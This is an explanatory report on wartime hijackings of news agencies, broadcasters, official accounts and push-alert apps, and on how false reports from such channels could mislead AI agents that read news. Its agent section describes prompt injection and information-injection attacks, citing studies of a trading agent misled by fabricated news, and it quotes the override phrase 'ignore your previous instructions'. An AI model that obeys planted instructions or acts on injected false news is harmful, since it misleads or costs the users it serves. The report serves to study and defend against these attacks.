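# Hijacked news and alert channels in wartime, and the risk to AI agents that read them

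## What does it mean for a trusted news channel to be hijacked?

On 31 May 2024, a false report that Poland would call up 200,000 citizens and send them to Ukraine appeared twice on the website of the Polish Press Agency (PAP), the country's state-owned news agency (Notes from Poland, *Fake Polish Press Agency reports on sending troops to Ukraine*, 2024). PAP withdrew the report both times and said that none of its staff had written it or sent it out.

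Newspapers, broadcasters and other subscribers seldom check each report a news agency sends them, because they trust the agency. People treat a national broadcaster, a ministry's account or an air-raid app in much the same way. A *trusted channel* is a news agency, broadcaster, official account or app whose messages people or machines accept because of who sends them. A *hijacked channel* is a trusted channel where an attacker sends messages through the outlet's real site, signal, account or app. Attackers have hijacked channels in several recent wars, and their audience now includes AI systems that search the news and then answer questions, make forecasts or place trades based on what they find.

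### Carriage, approval and truth

A reader can ask three questions about any message that arrives under an outlet's name: did it come through that outlet, did the outlet's editors approve it, and is it true? This report calls them the questions of carriage, approval and truth. They are easy to confuse because the answer to all three is yes for ordinary news, and a reader who is sure of the sender rarely asks the other two.

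The mobilisation story appeared on PAP's own service among genuine dispatches, but PAP had not approved it and it was false. Strictly, the first two facts are enough to make it a hijacking. An intruder could push a true story, such as an embarrassing leak, through a stolen account, and the channel would still be hijacked. The damage considered here, though, comes from false messages.

*Impersonation* means posing as an outlet, with a false logo, a cloned site or an imitated voice, without controlling the real one. It fails all three questions. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, videos with the logo of the broadcaster Euronews spread online. In one, a reporter in Dubai seemed to warn that Ukrainian looters were the city's biggest threat and that police had already detained 19 of them. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, found that the forgers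 had taken a fragment of a real Euronews clip with the correspondent Jane Witherspoon, padded it with stock footage and added an AI voice that imitated hers. In another fake, the Armenian prime minister was said to have a $170 million flat in the Emirates, which his spokesperson denied. On 10 March Euronews (2026) described a campaign, linked to pro-Russian actors, that was imitating reputable outlets to discredit the West and Ukraine.

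StopFake exposed the looters clip by establishing that Euronews had run no such story and by finding the original clip, in which Witherspoon mentions no looters. Both steps work only if the real outlet has not been compromised. Checking an outlet's own website is therefore a sound way to detect impersonation, but it makes a false story on a hijacked channel look confirmed. A reader who went to PAP's site to verify the mobilisation story during the minutes it was up would have found it there.

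Much of the press uses "hijacking" both for breaking into a real news channel and for faking its output. The misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard titled its 2026 report on forged news clips *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, although the forgers it describes did not need to break into anything. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) sets out NewsGuard's count, which runs from March 2023 to September 2026 and covers outlets in 21 countries. Of the fakes, 82 imitate Euronews and 25 imitate NewsGuard itself. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger hub* lists Le Monde, The Guardian, Der Spiegel and Fox News among the outlets whose websites one Russian operation cloned.

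The two kinds of attack fail different tests, so different evidence exposes them. *Provenance* is the record of where a message came from, who approved it and what anyone did to it on the way. A *digital signature* is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. Both are evidence of whether the outlet carried and approved a message. Good provenance records or signatures would expose a fake Euronews clip at once, but whether they would have exposed the PAP story depends on what the intruder controlled. Neither shows whether a message is true, because an editor can approve and sign a false story by mistake.

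### Borderline cases

Honest error is the simplest to place. A newspaper hears a rumour, checks it badly and prints it. The story came through the paper and its editors approved it, so it fails only on truth, and nobody has hijacked anything. The paper can put things right with a *retraction*, an outlet's notice that an item it carried was false or unauthorised. (The "unauthorised" is there for cases like PAP's, where the agency had to disown a report it never made.)

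Official accounts can also spread fake or mislabeled images without being hijacked. Tress reported in *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* that, in the first days of the Iran war, the UN special rapporteur Francesca Albanese shared AI-made photos of dead Iranian girls. Another UN official, Vanessa Frazier, posted an old photo of people killed by the Iranian regime and described them as children killed in strikes on schools. Both defended their posts. "The picture is not the issue: the facts are," Albanese said. Both officials used their own accounts, so any check on the sender would have passed both images.

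It is harder to tell a hijacking from an honest error when an honest outlet repeats a hijacked one. Suppose a Warsaw daily had copied the mobilisation story from PAP. The daily's own editors would have approved the item, so the daily would have made an honest error, but the text would still have come from an intruder. Readers would also have seen two sources where there was only one. *Corroboration* is support for a claim from a second source that did not get it from the first, so the daily's copy would not corroborate the story, and neither would any number of similar copies.

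A state broadcaster that lies on purpose also passes the tests of carriage and approval. RT and Sputnik, the Russian state's main outlets for foreign audiences, publish false claims through their own channels with their managers' consent. Even a perfect system for proving who sent a message would let these claims through. Judging the outlet's record helps here, but that is a separate matter from security. NewsGuard (2025) found that in 2025 covert Russian influence operations overtook official state media as the biggest source of the false claims about the war in Ukraine that it tracks. One plausible reason is that people are more likely to believe a false claim under a borrowed name than under a known propagandist's.

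The word "editors" is also hard to pin down. Poland's government took over the state media, including PAP, in December 2023. After the false mobilisation story, the opposition leader Jarosław Kaczyński complained that the government had illegally wrecked the country's "information institutions". In his view, the wrong people were already approving PAP's news. A disputed change of management is still not a hijacking in the sense used here, because an attacker is someone who has to get past the people running the outlet at the time. This practical distinction is less clear in a coup, when intruders may be running the outlet by the end of the day.

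Some stolen accounts were never trusted as news sources. In early March 2026 Nikita Bier, head of product at the social network X, said the company had found a man in Pakistan managing 31 accounts that posted AI-made war videos. All of them were hacked, and their usernames had changed on 27 February to "Iran War Monitor" or some variant. This was account theft, but not the hijacking of a trusted news channel. Nothing in Bier's post suggests that the owners were known sources of news, and the thief replaced their names with that of an invented outlet, which had no earlier trust to abuse. He presumably wanted the accounts for their followers, since X shares revenue only with users who have a sizable reach.

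Sources differ somewhat on the motive. An entry in the OECD's AI incident database, *AI-Generated Fake War Videos Spread via Hacked Accounts on X* (2026), describes the videos as promoting pro-Iran content, but its summary is AI-generated. Bier, who is a better source, said that nearly all the users who posted such fakes wanted the platform's payments and did not appear to have political motives.

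If the thief had taken a defence minister's account and kept the minister's name on it, that would have counted as hijacking a trusted channel. People act on such an account because of who holds it, so the holder's approval matters as an editor's does at a news outlet. A close parallel is the Associated Press's Twitter account, which a group named the Syrian Electronic Army seized in April 2013 to post a false report of explosions at the White House. An employee who misuses a valid password would also be hijacking the channel, because the message still goes out through the outlet without approval. In PAP's case, the leadership firmly rejected any suggestion that its own staff had spread the false report.

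### What a news-reading agent does

A *news-reading agent* is an AI system that gets news from searches or feeds and uses it to answer questions, make forecasts, send alerts or take actions. For example, on that Friday in May 2024, a traveller could have asked an agent that manages their bookings whether to keep a July trip to Warsaw. The agent would have worked roughly as follows.

1. Fetch: a program runs searches or polls news feeds and brings back pages.
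2. Select: it keeps a handful of them, by rank, date or familiarity of the source.
3. Read: the chosen text goes to a language model, along with the traveller's question.
4. Decide: the model weighs the items against one another and settles on an answer.
5. Act: the agent replies, sends a warning or cancels the hotel.

A program can complete that sequence without addressing any of the three questions. If it keeps a list of approved sites, the first two steps may roughly check carriage. Such a list would reject a cloned newspaper at an unfamiliar address but accept the PAP story. The program won't check approval unless somebody builds in that check.

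Agents that trade shares are the clearest example, because their actions cost money. The one Wang and Saxena (2026) built for *Fake News, Real Crashes* consists of about 130 lines of code around a single call to a language model. Each day it takes in market data (prices, volume, technical indicators) and text from news, social media and company data. It returns a decision to buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. Nobody filters the text for accuracy first. The design is deliberately simple, but the setting is realistic, since in 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading schemes, Wang and Saxena found none that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets.

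Some propagandists already target the step where AI systems fetch information. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported NewsGuard's conclusion that Pravda, a Moscow-based network, spreads falsehoods online to influence chatbots' answers rather than to persuade people directly.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

*Prompt injection* is text planted in what an AI reads that is meant to give it new instructions. For example, a recipe page might contain white text on a white background telling any AI that summarises the page to reply with a poem. An agent that does so has mistaken part of the web page for a request from its user. *Information injection* is a false factual claim planted in what an AI reads, with no instruction in it. For example, somebody might edit a museum's listing to say falsely that it closes on Thursday, and an agent might then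 advise its user to go on Friday. That agent has carried out its user's request properly, but with false information.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. They use "attribution confusion" for an agent's failure to tell its user's instructions from planted ones, and "judgment manipulation" for content that sways a decision without giving instructions, such as self-praise in a scientific paper that leads an AI reviewer to rate it more favourably. A defence may stop one but not the other. CaMeL, for example, takes the agent's sequence of actions only from the user's request, so nothing on a web page can add a step. Qu and colleagues credit it with full protection against planted instructions but find that it does not stop hostile content from distorting the model's judgement.

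They also state formally what sound judgement would require:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

J is the agent's decision, q the user's request, d the material it has to read and δ whatever an attacker adds. The decision should stay the same for every δ that does not change the answer a correct reasoner would give. Self-praise added to a paper clearly meets that condition. A false mobilisation order on a real agency's site fits it badly. Poland was not mobilising, so the true answer had not changed, but a sensible person with only PAP's feed to go on would have changed their answer. An agent in that position can reason without fault and still be wrong, and better reasoning about that one feed would not help.

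A hijacked outlet mostly delivers information injection, meaning false facts rather than planted instructions. Hijackers write chiefly for people, and a line such as "ignore your previous instructions" would alert subscribers to the intrusion, whereas a false fact looks like any other news item. As Wang and Saxena describe it, the agent is already instructed to treat news as evidence and act on it, so a plausible fake needs no accompanying command. In their tests, fabricated news changed the agent's trades far more often than planted instructions did. An intruder with full control of a site could do both, publishing false news and hiding instructions in the page where human readers would not see them.

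Researchers score both kinds of attack by the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which planted text changed the agent's decision, as the study at hand defines a change. Wang and Saxena run the agent once on untouched material to get a baseline, add the planted text, run it ten more times and count the runs that differ:

attack success rate = (runs whose decision differs from the baseline) ÷ (all runs with the planted text)

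A run counts as different if the action or the number of shares changes, in either direction. A high rate therefore means that the text changed the agent's decisions, but it doesn't show whether the attacker could choose the direction, which the paper reports separately. The baseline run has the model's randomness switched off and the attack runs have a little randomness, so chance may account for some of the changes.

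In the study, the attacker can post only from a public account. The researchers did not test the hijacking of an outlet such as the Associated Press or Reuters, which would be a stronger attack. They call their results a lower bound for that case. This is a reasonable expectation, because their agent responded to signs of credibility such as a named source, and a post from a hijacked agency would come from the real source.

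## How have news agencies and broadcasters been hijacked?

The attackers who put the mobilisation story on PAP's service got in through one employee. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, told PAP the next day that malware had captured the employee's passwords and that the attackers had prepared the operation over a longer period. Other hijackings also began with a stolen password or a flaw in a website. They differ much more in where the false message appeared: the outlet's website, the feed it sells to other newsrooms, a social media account or the broadcast signal. A person or program watching one of these may miss a false message on another.

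### Poland: a false story on the wire

The mobilisation report, marked "urgent", went out at 2 pm on 31 May 2024. Newsday described it as looking unprofessional. It announced that former soldiers and ordinary civilians would be called up on 1 July and sent to Ukraine. PAP withdrew it after eight minutes, and Jan Grabiec, the prime minister's chief of staff, called it untrue on X a quarter of an hour after it appeared. The intruder published it again at 2.20 pm, so PAP had evidently removed the item before shutting the intruder out. PAP withdrew the second copy too, and later that afternoon its leadership said that the agency had found and blocked the path the attackers had used.

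A news agency sends dispatches to newspapers, broadcasters and other clients over its *wire*, often straight into their computer systems, and publishes some of the same material on its public website. The false PAP story went out by both routes, though many reports mentioned only the website. PAP's statement, which the Baltic disinformation centre BECID quotes in *The Polish Prime Minister did not announce the mobilization* (2024), said that both false reports appeared in the agency's Daily Information Service and that PAP had removed them from the website. Polskie Radio's *Cyberattack on Poland's national Press Agency PAP* (2024) also reports both places, and Newsday says the second copy went "to the wire". PAP's leaders thanked subscribers for helping to stop the story quickly, which suggests that subscribers had received it.

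The false story was more dangerous on the wire. "Everyone uses PAP," Gawkowski told the daily Gazeta Wyborcza, according to TVP World. Polish newsrooms nevertheless seem to have coped well, and the minister thanked them for quickly recognising the story as disinformation.

The rumour of a Polish call-up lasted longer abroad. On the same day, a Facebook user in Estonia repeated it and noted that the news had appeared briefly on the Polish agency's site. The user guessed that the agency had removed it to avoid a panic, so PAP's withdrawal became a reason to believe the story. The post also linked the supposed call-up to the departure of General Martin Herem, the commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, suggesting he was leaving to avoid sending his men to Ukraine. Herem told BECID's fact-checkers that he knew of no such plan in Poland or the Baltic states, and that he had explained his reasons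 for leaving several times.

Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed Russia that afternoon and pointed to the European Parliament elections a week later. The ministers were more certain than the public evidence justifies. Gawkowski said the first data from the servers confirmed a planned attack. TVP World presented this as confirmation that the hackers were Russian, but in the words it quotes, he says only that the attack was planned. The experts TVP Info (2024) interviewed based their arguments on the story's content and the method used. Michał Marek of the Jagiellonian University said the story fitted a propaganda line that Poland's government, under American pressure, is pushing the country into war. Agnieszka Legucka, a Russia analyst at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, compared it with a recent forgery of the website of the EU's mission in Kyiv, which carried a false plan to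 deport and mobilise more than 800,000 Ukrainians living abroad.

These arguments make Russia, or its ally Belarus, the most likely suspect, though a sympathiser could have written the same text. Polish prosecutors were more cautious when they opened a case. The Record's *Poland to probe Russia-linked cyberattack on state news agency* (2024) quotes them as referring to an "undetermined person or persons" working in or for foreign intelligence. The offence carries at least eight years in prison. Russia's embassy in Warsaw told Reuters that it knew nothing about the attack and would not comment.

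### Czechia: a false story on the website only

Five weeks earlier, at about 11 am on 23 April 2024, an attacker published two invented texts in Czech and English on České noviny, a public news site run by the Czech News Agency, ČTK. According to the main one, the Czech security service BIS had foiled a plot to murder Peter Pellegrini, the newly elected president of Slovakia. TASR's *Hackers Hit CTK Web, Release Fake News on Failed Attempt* (2024) quotes a passage in which Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Prague, a real diplomat named in the text, faced expulsion for his part in the plot. The other text was a made-up statement about the plot attributed to the Czech foreign minister, Jan Lipavský. Users of the České noviny phone app also received notifications.

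The Czech daily Deník N was first to report the hack. The foreign ministry called the planted story a hoax, and ČTK then disowned it. The forgery was careless, with Pellegrini's name misspelled in the headline. Rozanek's *Hacker infiltrates Czech News Agency's website, posts fake news* notes that the texts also lacked the usual structure of a ČTK report and contained errors of Czech style. ČTK had removed them by 1.37 pm, when TASR sent its own report, so they were online for less than three hours. That afternoon, search engines still had cached copies, and the Czech version of the MSN portal, which takes content from České noviny, was still showing the texts.

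ČTK's spokeswoman, Martina Vašíčková, said that the attacker had broken into an account in the website's publishing system and that the agency's wire was unaffected. ČTK puts about 15 per cent of its news service on České noviny, and clients get the full service through a separate system, Infobank, and other channels (CTK, 2024). The false story about an assassination plot therefore reached programs that polled the public website or found MSN's copy through a web search, but not newspapers whose computers took in ČTK's wire.

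Many news-reading agents find news through web search, which covers public sites much better than subscribers' feeds. ČTK's public site and its subscriber feed have different logins and different people able to publish, and in April 2024 only the public site was compromised. An agent that records only "ČTK reported it" misses this difference. A sensible record would name the outlet and say whether the item came from the site or the feed.

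The difference also allows a simple check. České noviny carries a selection from the wire, so a genuine ČTK story on the site should also appear on the wire. The assassination story did not, and a client with access to both could have caught it automatically, without any judgement about Slovak politics. The same check would have missed the Polish mobilisation story, because the intruder there had reached both places.

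No one has published evidence that ties the Czech attack to a particular group. In The Daily Beast's *News Agency Hack Spawns Presidential Assassination Hoax*, an unnamed Czech intelligence official says that the attack probably came from Russia, because the content was directed against Ukraine, and that the hackers might have used AI to write it. The Record's *Hackers publish fake story about Ukrainians attempting to assassinate Slovak president* compares the attack to those of Ghostwriter, a hacking group that the security company Mandiant links to the Belarusian government. Ghostwriter usually sends journalists deceptive emails, steals their logins and plants stories in their outlets' publishing systems. One of its Polish stories claimed that a migrant had murdered a priest, and was disproved when people telephoned the priest.

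In another Polish case, in March 2021, hackers put a false warning of a radioactive cloud on the websites of the country's atomic energy agency and health ministry. According to VSquare, they expected the agency to delete it quickly, so they used the hijacked Facebook profiles of local politicians to post links to an archived copy. The warning stayed readable under the agency's name after the agency had taken it down.

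### Qatar: false quotations and a real blockade

The hijacking of the Qatar News Agency (QNA) in May 2017 took about five weeks to prepare. The Peninsula's *How QNA website was hacked?* (2017) lists the steps, which interior ministry investigators described at a press conference that July. On 19 April someone scanned the whole website through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Three days later the intruder exploited a flaw in the site to install malicious programs, then shared the flaw with another person over Skype. On 28 April the attackers collected the passwords and emails of all the agency's employees. They ran a last test on 20 May. At 12.13 am on 24 May, false quotations from the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, appeared on the site.

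The attackers had placed the emir's supposed remarks in a Qatar News Agency (QNA) report on a military ceremony he had attended. The remarks called Iran an "Islamic power", praised Hamas and described tensions with the Trump administration. Harding (2017), in *Qatar begins probe after state news agency hacked*, adds that QNA's Twitter account carried a false story that the foreign minister had withdrawn Qatar's ambassadors from several nearby countries. Later that morning, the emir's supposed remarks ran along the bottom of a video on the agency's YouTube channel. Anyone who compared QNA's website, Twitter feed and videos would have found that they agreed, because the same attackers had reached all three.

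Qatar's government says it sent out denials within 45 minutes, but regaining the site took longer. The foreign ministry said that day, in *An Official Source at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2017), that it took four hours, while the investigators later said they contained the attack at 3 am. They recovered the last social media account at 7 pm.

By then the quotations had spread across the region. Broadcasters and newspapers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reported them, and Saudi government outlets kept doing so after the denial. Those two countries, along with Bahrain and Egypt, immediately banned Qatari media. On 5 June the four countries cut diplomatic and trade ties with Qatar, and they later presented 13 demands, including that Qatar close the broadcaster Al Jazeera.

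The Gulf monarchies had quarrelled over Qatar's support for the Muslim Brotherhood since at least 2013, so the false story alone does not explain the blockade. Qatar's Government Communications Office, in *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), calls the false comments a "pretext". If that is right, the neighbouring governments were not deceived, and checking the story's origin would not have changed what they did. The false quotations would still have helped them justify the blockade to their own publics, who could not easily tell that the state agency had been hijacked.

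There is better evidence about who was responsible here than in most of the other cases, but all of it has limits. The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a reprint from the Washington Post, reports that US intelligence agencies had information that senior Emirati officials discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before publication. The American officials spoke anonymously and did not know whether the Emirates had carried out the hack or paid someone else to do it. The Emirati ambassador in Washington called the report false. DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017) reports a similar denial by Anwar Gargash, the Emirati minister of state for foreign affairs.

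Qatar's own evidence consists mostly of internet addresses. Its investigators traced one login to an iPhone in what they called a "siege" country. They also found a burst of visits around the time of publication, which they interpreted as the plotters checking on their work. Gulf Times reports only 45 visits in the fifteen minutes before the false story and 41 in the fifteen minutes after, the later ones mainly from the Emirates. Internet addresses can mislead because an attacker can route traffic through another country, and the investigators were working for a party to the dispute. They did have help from the FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency, according to the interior ministry's preliminary findings, which Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in June 2017 as *Ministry of the Interior Statement on Piracy Crime on Qatar News Agency*. The American intelligence is stronger evidence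 because it came from a country with friends on both sides.

### Kuwait: an official account, and some doubt

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, the Twitter account of Kuwait's state news agency, KUNA, falsely announced that the United States would withdraw all its forces from Kuwait within three days. The post cited a letter to the defence minister from the commander of Camp Arifjan, the main American base there. According to a follow-up post, the minister called the letter unexpected and was asking the Pentagon for details. The story was believable that week because a draft American letter that seemed to signal a withdrawal from Iraq had just leaked.

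The posts appeared at about 1.42 pm. KUNA deleted them within minutes without explanation, and did not announce that its account had been hacked until 2.16 pm, according to the timeline in DFRLab's *Alleged hack of Kuwaiti News Agency tweets bodes poorly* (2020). CyberScoop's *Kuwait's state news agency says hackers breached its Twitter* reports that Reuters published a brief article based on the posts. Anyone who then checked KUNA against Reuters could have mistaken that article for independent confirmation.

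KUNA said the report had never run on its general wire, according to AFP's *Kuwait denies US troop pullout, says news agency hacked* (2020). The case thus resembles the Czech one, in which attackers compromised a public-facing channel but not the client feed. KUNA also urged people to rely on correct and official sources, but the false report had come from a verified official account.

Arab Times (2020) reported that a government spokesman blamed malware and that the information minister set up a committee to investigate. Neither named a culprit. DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, suggested that KUNA might instead have made a reporting mistake in the middle of a crisis and claimed a hack to avoid embarrassment. It had no direct evidence for this and thought such excuses were more common among politicians and celebrities than among news outlets. If KUNA did make a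 mistake and lie about it, there was no hijacking. Outsiders usually learn that a channel was hijacked from its owner, who has a stake in how the incident is explained.

DFRLab noticed that KUNA's staff posted through Hootsuite, a tool that lets a team share social media accounts. Such tools give attackers more ways in. In April 2013, a week before the false Associated Press tweet, the Syrian Electronic Army took over accounts at the American radio network NPR. The attackers emailed staff a link to supposed news. When someone clicked, they searched that person's inbox for passwords until they found one for the tool NPR used to run its Twitter accounts. They got into the system behind NPR's website the same way, and the posts they vandalised there spread automatically to the sites of local member stations that had not been broken into.

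### Ukraine: four outlets with the same story, and an altered archive

On 18 February 2024, the same false report appeared on several Ukrainian news outlets, claiming that Russian forces had destroyed a Ukrainian special forces unit in Avdiivka, an eastern city that Russia had just captured. Ukraine had withdrawn its troops, and its authorities had given no sign of such a loss. The Record's *Several Ukrainian media outlets attacked by Russian hackers* lists the targets as the large online newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, the business site Liga.net, and the news sites Apostrophe and Telegraf.

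Liga.net removed the story as soon as it noticed it, but the site's software had already shared it on the outlet's X account. Ukrainska Pravda lost control of its own X account that evening, and the hackers posted the Avdiivka claim there too. A program that counted outlets would have found the story well supported, because all four were real, separately owned Ukrainian publications with no obvious reason to spread Russian propaganda. The identical wording was the best clue, but that is also normal in the news, because outlets routinely reprint agency copy.

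Ukraine's state cybersecurity agency announced the attack on Telegram the same day, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Cybersecurity agency* (2024). It blamed Russian hackers without naming a group. The agency's emergency response team counted several dozen attacks on Ukrainian media and their staff in 2023 and believed that most victims never reported theirs. In June 2023, hackers knocked out some websites of Suspilne, the public broadcaster, and then posted false news on them.

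Ukrainska Pravda was hacked again on 7 May 2026, this time by hackers who had obtained the passwords of some of its columnists. They published one propaganda text under several names, including those of the anti-corruption campaigner Daryna Kaleniuk and the novelist Oksana Zabuzhko. The text described "nationalists" or "Nazis", rather than Russia, as Ukraine's main enemy. Readers who knew either woman's work would have found this absurd. According to IPI's *Ukrainska Pravda hacked by Russian sources* (2026), the newsroom attributed the attack to Russian actors because of what the text said and gave no technical evidence.

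In Zabuzhko's case the hackers overwrote a blog post from 2008. Editors watch the top of the home page, and few people check whether an eighteen-year-old post still has its original wording. A search engine or an AI agent could easily treat such a page as settled because it is old. Preferring long-established pages to new ones is usually a reasonable way to avoid recent fakes, but it would make an agent more exposed to this kind of tampering.

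### Official accounts: the Czech prime minister

On the morning of 8 April 2025, the X account of Petr Fiala, then prime minister of Czechia, posted a claim that Russian forces had attacked Czech soldiers near the border of Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave on the Baltic. The account had more than 366,000 followers, according to Litnarovych in *Czech PM's Account Hacked With False Claim of Russian Attack Near Kaliningrad*. A government spokeswoman denied the claim, and Fiala's staff deleted it, along with false posts about the Czech response to American tariffs.

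The Kyiv Independent's *Hackers target Czech PM's X account, post fake claim of Russian attack* pointed out that Kaliningrad lies between Poland and Lithuania and does not border Czechia. This made the post doubtful but did not disprove it, since Czech soldiers could have been nearby on NATO duty. The government did not say publicly who was responsible or how they got into the account. A prime minister announces some things on X before anyone else can report them, so a reader who looked for a second source in the first minutes would have found none, whether the post was true or false.

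### Broadcasters: the studio and the signal

Editors prepare a television report in the newsroom, *playout* software puts it on air at the scheduled time, and a link carries it to a satellite, transmitter or streaming service, which passes it on to viewers. An attacker can break into the systems at the start of this chain or override the signal further along.

An intruder inside the newsroom or playout system sends material out through the station's own equipment, so everyone downstream receives the same thing. An attacker can also override the signal in transit. Many satellites repeat whatever reaches them on a given frequency, so an attacker with a strong enough transmitter can drown out the station and have the satellite relay the attacker's pictures. The station's own output is unaffected, so its website and online stream may show nothing unusual, and viewers who receive the channel by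 cable or another satellite may see the normal programme.

Hackers interrupted Iranian state television at least twice in 2022. In January, a clip cut into a broadcast for about ten seconds, praising the leaders of an exiled opposition group and calling for the death of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The security company Check Point examined files from the attack and found scripts that stopped the station's playout software and played the attackers' video instead, along with programs for destroying data. In October, during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, a group called Edalat-e Ali interrupted an evening news programme and showed Khamenei with a target over his face.

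On 18 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, several channels showed footage of the women's protests and calls to go out into the streets. The broadcaster told viewers that the enemy had interfered with satellite signals, and Iranian officials blamed Israel. A similar interruption on 18 January 2026 showed satellite viewers the exiled crown prince Reza Pahlavi and an appeal to the security forces not to aim their weapons at the people. The broadcaster reported only a brief disruption from an unknown source.

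These were calls to revolt more than false news, and few viewers probably mistook them for the state's own message. They were unapproved, but they are hard to judge as true or false. They would be strange input for an agent that transcribes television, but fairly easy to recognise.

The Russian cases of 2023 were more deceptive, because the attackers imitated the authorities. On 22 February listeners to commercial radio stations in several Russian cities heard sirens and a false warning to take shelter from a missile strike. The emergencies ministry said hackers had broken into the stations' servers, while Gazprom-Media, which owned several of the stations, said the attack had hit the company that relayed their signal by satellite. Listeners could not have told which had been breached. On 5 June some stations near the Ukrainian border broadcast a fake address by President Vladimir Putin declaring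 martial law in border regions and a general mobilisation. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called it a hack. In both cases people suspected Ukraine or its supporters, mostly because the messages served their interests.

A similar hijacking had hit Ukraine a year earlier. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into the Russian invasion, the text ticker on the television channel Ukraine 24 carried a message in President Volodymyr Zelensky's name telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. A *deepfake*, an AI-made imitation of a real person, showed him giving the same order in a video that spread on social media and through the channel's hacked website. His head sat oddly on his body, and his voice sounded wrong. Ukraine 24 said that enemy hackers had broken into its ticker and site, and Zelensky responded the same day with a genuine video. The ticker message may have been more dangerous than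 the deepfake, because plain text has no face or voice to check and a program can read it directly.

In December 2023 attackers interrupted streaming television services, and viewers in the Emirates saw a bulletin about the war in Gaza with what appeared to be an AI-generated newsreader, who did not belong to any real channel. Microsoft's analysts attributed the operation to a group that works for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and found that it had also reached audiences in Britain and Canada. The attackers had taken over the delivery service rather than the outlets whose programmes it carried, so the outlets had nothing to retract.

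The table lists the cases by date. "Time up" means how long the message stayed on the channel, not counting copies elsewhere.

| Date and channel | Way in | Message | Where it came out | Time up | Who got the blame, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017, Qatar News Agency | Website flaw, malware, stolen passwords | Emir praises Hamas and Iran | Website, Twitter, YouTube | About 3 to 4 hours on the site | UAE: US intelligence, internet addresses; UAE denies it |
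| Jan 2020, KUNA (Kuwait) | Malware, according to the government | US troops to leave in 3 days | Twitter, not the general wire | Minutes | Nobody; an honest error remains possible |
| Mar 2022, Ukraine 24 | Ticker and website | Zelensky orders surrender | Live ticker, website | Unclear | "Enemy" hackers, according to the channel |
| Jan and Oct 2022, Iranian state TV | Playout software in January | Anti-Khamenei clips | Live television | Seconds | Opposition groups; Edalat-e Ali claimed October |
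| Feb 2023, Russian radio | Station servers or satellite relay (accounts differ) | Missile strike, take shelter | Live radio | Unclear | Ukraine or its supporters: motive |
| June 2023, Russian stations near Ukraine | Unclear | Putin declares martial law and mobilisation | Live broadcast | Unclear | Ukraine or its supporters: motive |
| Dec 2023, streaming services (UAE and elsewhere) | Delivery service | Gaza bulletin with AI newsreader | Streamed television | Unclear | Iran: Microsoft's analysis |
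| Feb 2024, Ukrainska Pravda and three other outlets | Unclear | Special forces unit destroyed in Avdiivka | Websites, X accounts | Unclear | Russia: state cybersecurity agency, no group named |
| Apr 2024, ČTK (Czechia) | Website publishing account | Ukrainian plot to kill Pellegrini | Website and app, not the wire | Under 3 hours | Russia or Belarus: content and method |
| May 2024, PAP (Poland) | Employee's stolen passwords | 200,000 Poles to fight in Ukraine | Wire and website | 8 minutes, then a second copy | Russia: content, timing, undisclosed server data |
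| Apr 2025, Czech prime minister | Unclear | Russia attacks Czech troops | X account | Unclear | Nobody |
| June 2025, Iranian state TV | Satellite signal, according to the broadcaster | Calls to protest | Satellite television | Unclear | Israel: wartime motive |
| Jan 2026, Iranian state TV | Satellite signal | Appeal to security forces | Satellite television | Brief | Unknown source, according to the broadcaster |
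| May 2026, Ukrainska Pravda | Columnists' passwords | "Nazis" are Ukraine's real enemy | Blog section, including a 2008 post | Unclear | Russia: content |

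## How have phone apps and emergency alerts been hijacked?

A phone app can send a message to millions of phones at once, with a loud alarm, in the middle of the night, whereas a false report on a news site misleads only the people who see it there or read a copy. Hackers have exploited this during the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. On the night of 1 November 2026, they sent false nuclear warnings to phones in Ukraine and, about three hours later, to phones in Russia.

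### The route of a push notification

A *push notification* is a message that an app's owner sends to a phone without the user opening the app. On most phones it travels like this:

1. When somebody installs the app and allows notifications, Apple's or Google's delivery service issues a token, a long code that identifies that app on that phone. The app passes the token to its owner's server.
2. An operator logs in to a console, often an ordinary web page, and picks a type of alert and a region, or types a text.
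3. The owner's server looks up the tokens for that region and sends the message to the delivery service, along with a secret key that belongs to the app's owner.
4. The delivery service checks the key and passes the message on to the phones.
5. Each phone shows the message under the app's name and icon, with whatever sound the owner has chosen.

The main checks on an alert are the operator's login and the app owner's key, and a thief who has these credentials can pass both. Apple and Google cannot tell whether Kyiv is under attack, and delaying real warnings to find out would lead to deaths, so the phone shows whatever the owner's server sends. An alert that reaches a phone may therefore be unauthorized or false, depending on who was at the console.

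The operator is often the easiest target. An attacker who steals the operator's login or infects their work computer can send alerts as the operator would, and the system delivers them as usual. If the server doesn't properly check who is sending it commands, an attacker can also bypass the console and use the server's *API* (application programming interface), the set of commands that lets other programs use it. Many app owners pay another company to send their notifications. An intruder at that company, or anyone who copied the owner's key, could send alerts without touching the owner's own systems. Taking over Apple's or Google's notification service would let an attacker imitate any app, but that would be far harder. Tampering with a single phone would deceive only that phone's user.

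An attacker could also deceive the operator instead of tampering with the equipment, for example with a fake report from a radar crew. The operator would then approve the alert, so it would count as an honest error under the definitions used here.

Governments can also reach phones without an app. In *cell broadcast*, for example, mobile networks transmit a warning to every phone within range of chosen masts. A hacked app therefore need not affect the government's own alerts.

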